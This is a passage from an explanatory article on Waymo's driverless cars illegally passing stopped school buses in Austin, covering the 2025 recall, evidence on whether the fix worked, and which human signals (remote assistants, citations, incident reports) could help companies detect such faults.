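In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses with the stop arm out and traced it to the change in the August release. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the company installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The repair was complete eight weeks after the first known event. At the rate the regulator gives, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

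On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall. Waymo had finished installing the fix a week earlier. Topka also asked whether the company had stopped driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin district had requested. According to the district, Waymo declined. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

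### Did the fix work?

The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The school districts had counted more. Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The faulty release didn't exist in May, and Waymo deployed it widely only in mid-September, so some of the violations probably had other causes, which this update may not have fixed.

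Violations continued, and School Transportation News reports that Austin's total had reached 24 by the middle of January 2026. There were 19 in the roughly 14 weeks up to late November, or about 1.4 a week. Five more followed over the next seven weeks, which is one per school week if schools were open for five of those weeks. At the earlier rate, five school weeks would have brought seven violations on average, and five or fewer about 30% of the time. The early figures are therefore compatible with either a modest improvement or none.

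At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, as described earlier, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant, who wrongly replied that the bus's signals were off. The November update, which makes the car stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, presumably couldn't help after that reply. The category "passed a stopped school bus" therefore includes both a bad prediction about what another driver wanted, which engineers can correct in software, and a person's misreading of the scene.

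The January case also shows a danger of learning from other traffic. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four cars driven by people then passed the bus before the assistant answered, and another followed the Waymo past it. If the car had treated the drivers around it as demonstrators, it would have collected four action mismatches while it waited, all of them evidence that waiting was wrong. If it had then decided by majority vote, it would have passed the bus even without the assistant's answer.

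The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo recorded the district's school buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company as saying that the recordings covered "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that perception was also part of the problem, although the recall report had described only a fault in how the cars chose what to do. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

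Pickford complained to the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticket goes to one human driver while thousands of others keep passing buses, whereas Waymo's many cars share their software. But shared software is also supposed to be the advantage of a fleet, since one correction can improve every car overnight, though only if it addresses the right cause.

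In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had been effective, as Chen (2026) describes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents took place after the fix was complete. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's early figures, in which 19 of the 24 violations came before 24 November. The agency must be counting later incidents, incidents in other places or a narrower selection.

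Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If citations are a fair measure, that is much better evidence of progress than anything from the first winter. There were roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. Even at one violation every two weeks, half the rate seen after the update, Austin alone would have recorded about ten, so a count of zero is very unlikely to be luck. But citations miss some violations. The first event in Waymo's own chronology didn't lead to one. The regulator will have to establish what the cars did, including where no camera or police officer was watching.

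### Better than human drivers?

Waymo also argues that its cars do better than people around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, a number he says the district has since reduced. Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in about half a school year, which would be about 48 in a full year, or about 0.5% of the human total. They would therefore have the lower rate only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met Austin's school buses. His statement doesn't include that share, and it would have to be larger for the claim to hold if human drivers now commit fewer violations.

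Even if the claim is correct, a fleet with a better overall record than human drivers could still have a blind spot and fail every time under one particular combination of lights, lanes and traffic.

### What companies learn from people

In the recall report, Waymo says that its monitoring recorded an event, engineers noticed that the rate of such events was rising, and they then searched for the cause. Waymo doesn't mention a model that predicted the failure, nor does its account suggest that it used the MIT and Microsoft method or anything derived from it. But the company did receive several kinds of human judgement during 2025 and 2026, most of which have a counterpart in the research.

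| Human signal | Nearest equivalent in the research | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver takes over during a test drive | Correction | A driverless taxi in service has nobody on board to do it |
| A remote assistant answers a question | The overseer's answer when the car asks for help | The car must first be uncertain enough to ask |
| A bus camera records a violation, and police issue a citation | Correction that arrives after the event | It records objections but no approvals |
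| An emergency crew or transit driver reports an incident | Correction that arrives after the event | Most people don't report what they see |
| A school district provides buses for recordings | Labels from states that somebody has selected | It covers only dangers that are already known |

The table has no demonstrations because nobody drives a driverless taxi in normal service. To collect demonstrations, a company would have to put people at the wheel.

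An overseer in the car, as in the research, sees roughly what the car could see and may become bored or distracted. A camera on the bus films the car from outside and runs at every stop. But it keeps footage only of vehicles that break the rule, so the district's records contain objections but no approvals. Dawid-Skene needs both to estimate how often objections occur. Waymo could supply the approvals from its recordings of encounters in which its cars waited properly. These are presumably the great majority of the thousands of school-bus encounters it says its cars have each week.

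If "thousands" of encounters a week meant 2,000, the cars met about 14,000 school buses in the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations. That is one citation in roughly 1,200 encounters, close to the one ambulance per thousand white vehicles in the earlier examples. At that rate, a fleet needs about 3,500 encounters for a 95% chance of at least one violation, and Waymo's fleet would have had that many in less than two weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because the true number of encounters may be much higher and some violations went without a citation.

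The fleet thus encountered the problem quickly, but a single overseer would almost certainly have missed it. Twelve citations in about 14 million miles is one per 1.2 million miles, and a safety driver who covered 200 miles a day would need about 16 years to drive that far. A hundred safety drivers would need two months. They could encounter the problem much sooner by driving only near school buses at the start and end of the school day, but the company would first have to suspect school buses.

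Remote assistance has the opposite weakness. It supplies a human judgement within seconds, where the car needs it, but only if the car sends a request. Cars that drove on because their software had calculated that they were in the way had no reason to send one. It is also unclear whether assistants at different companies would have given equally good answers. In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) writes that companies' policies and standards for these workers vary widely.

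People outside the companies have begun to find their own ways to deal with problems with the cars. GSMinfo reports that police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it contacts support. In San Francisco, bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo's cars, and the city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month. Each entry may be a written objection to a car's driving, which bus drivers in Austin had not recorded. The company can use an entry to improve the driving only if it can match it to the right moment in the car's recordings.

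New rules in California may make that easier. Volný reports that since July 2026, police officers there can write a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice gives the time, place, registration number and a description of what the car did. The company has to pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody could have been injured. With the time and place, engineers can look up what the sensors recorded and what the software was trying to do. They are therefore less likely to link the objection to the wrong observation than when someone grabs the steering wheel late. The rules are also meant to make companies respond to emergency services within 30 seconds and take no more than two minutes to clear an area that officials have closed.

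### Whether to keep driving while the cause is unknown

When a company knows that its cars make a mistake but doesn't yet know why, it has to decide whether to keep them on the road. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria the company should use, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars.

One answer is to apply the cost rule for asking for help. A fleet operator can do the equivalent of asking by withdrawing its cars, or putting people in them, while the risk lasts. School buses run at predictable hours, so granting the Austin district's request would have removed most of the risk, and Waymo would have lost a few hours' business on school days. Waymo evidently weighed the risk against the lost business differently. It told FOX 7 that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers did, and that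 the fault had caused no collisions.

A pause in driving near school buses would have prevented violations there, but it would also have kept the company from learning whether an update had worked. Safety drivers would have avoided this trade-off, because the cars could have kept encountering buses while someone sat ready to brake. The drivers could also have corrected the cars' mistakes at every encounter.

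For now, companies largely decide for themselves when a repair is good enough. According to the recall report, Waymo released its update after "successful validation", but the report doesn't give the tests or the results. Axios notes that driverless cars have arrived before uniform safety standards for them. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and to draft its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. It also planned to meet the developers by the end of July 2026 to hear how they intended to improve their cars' behaviour around emergency crews.
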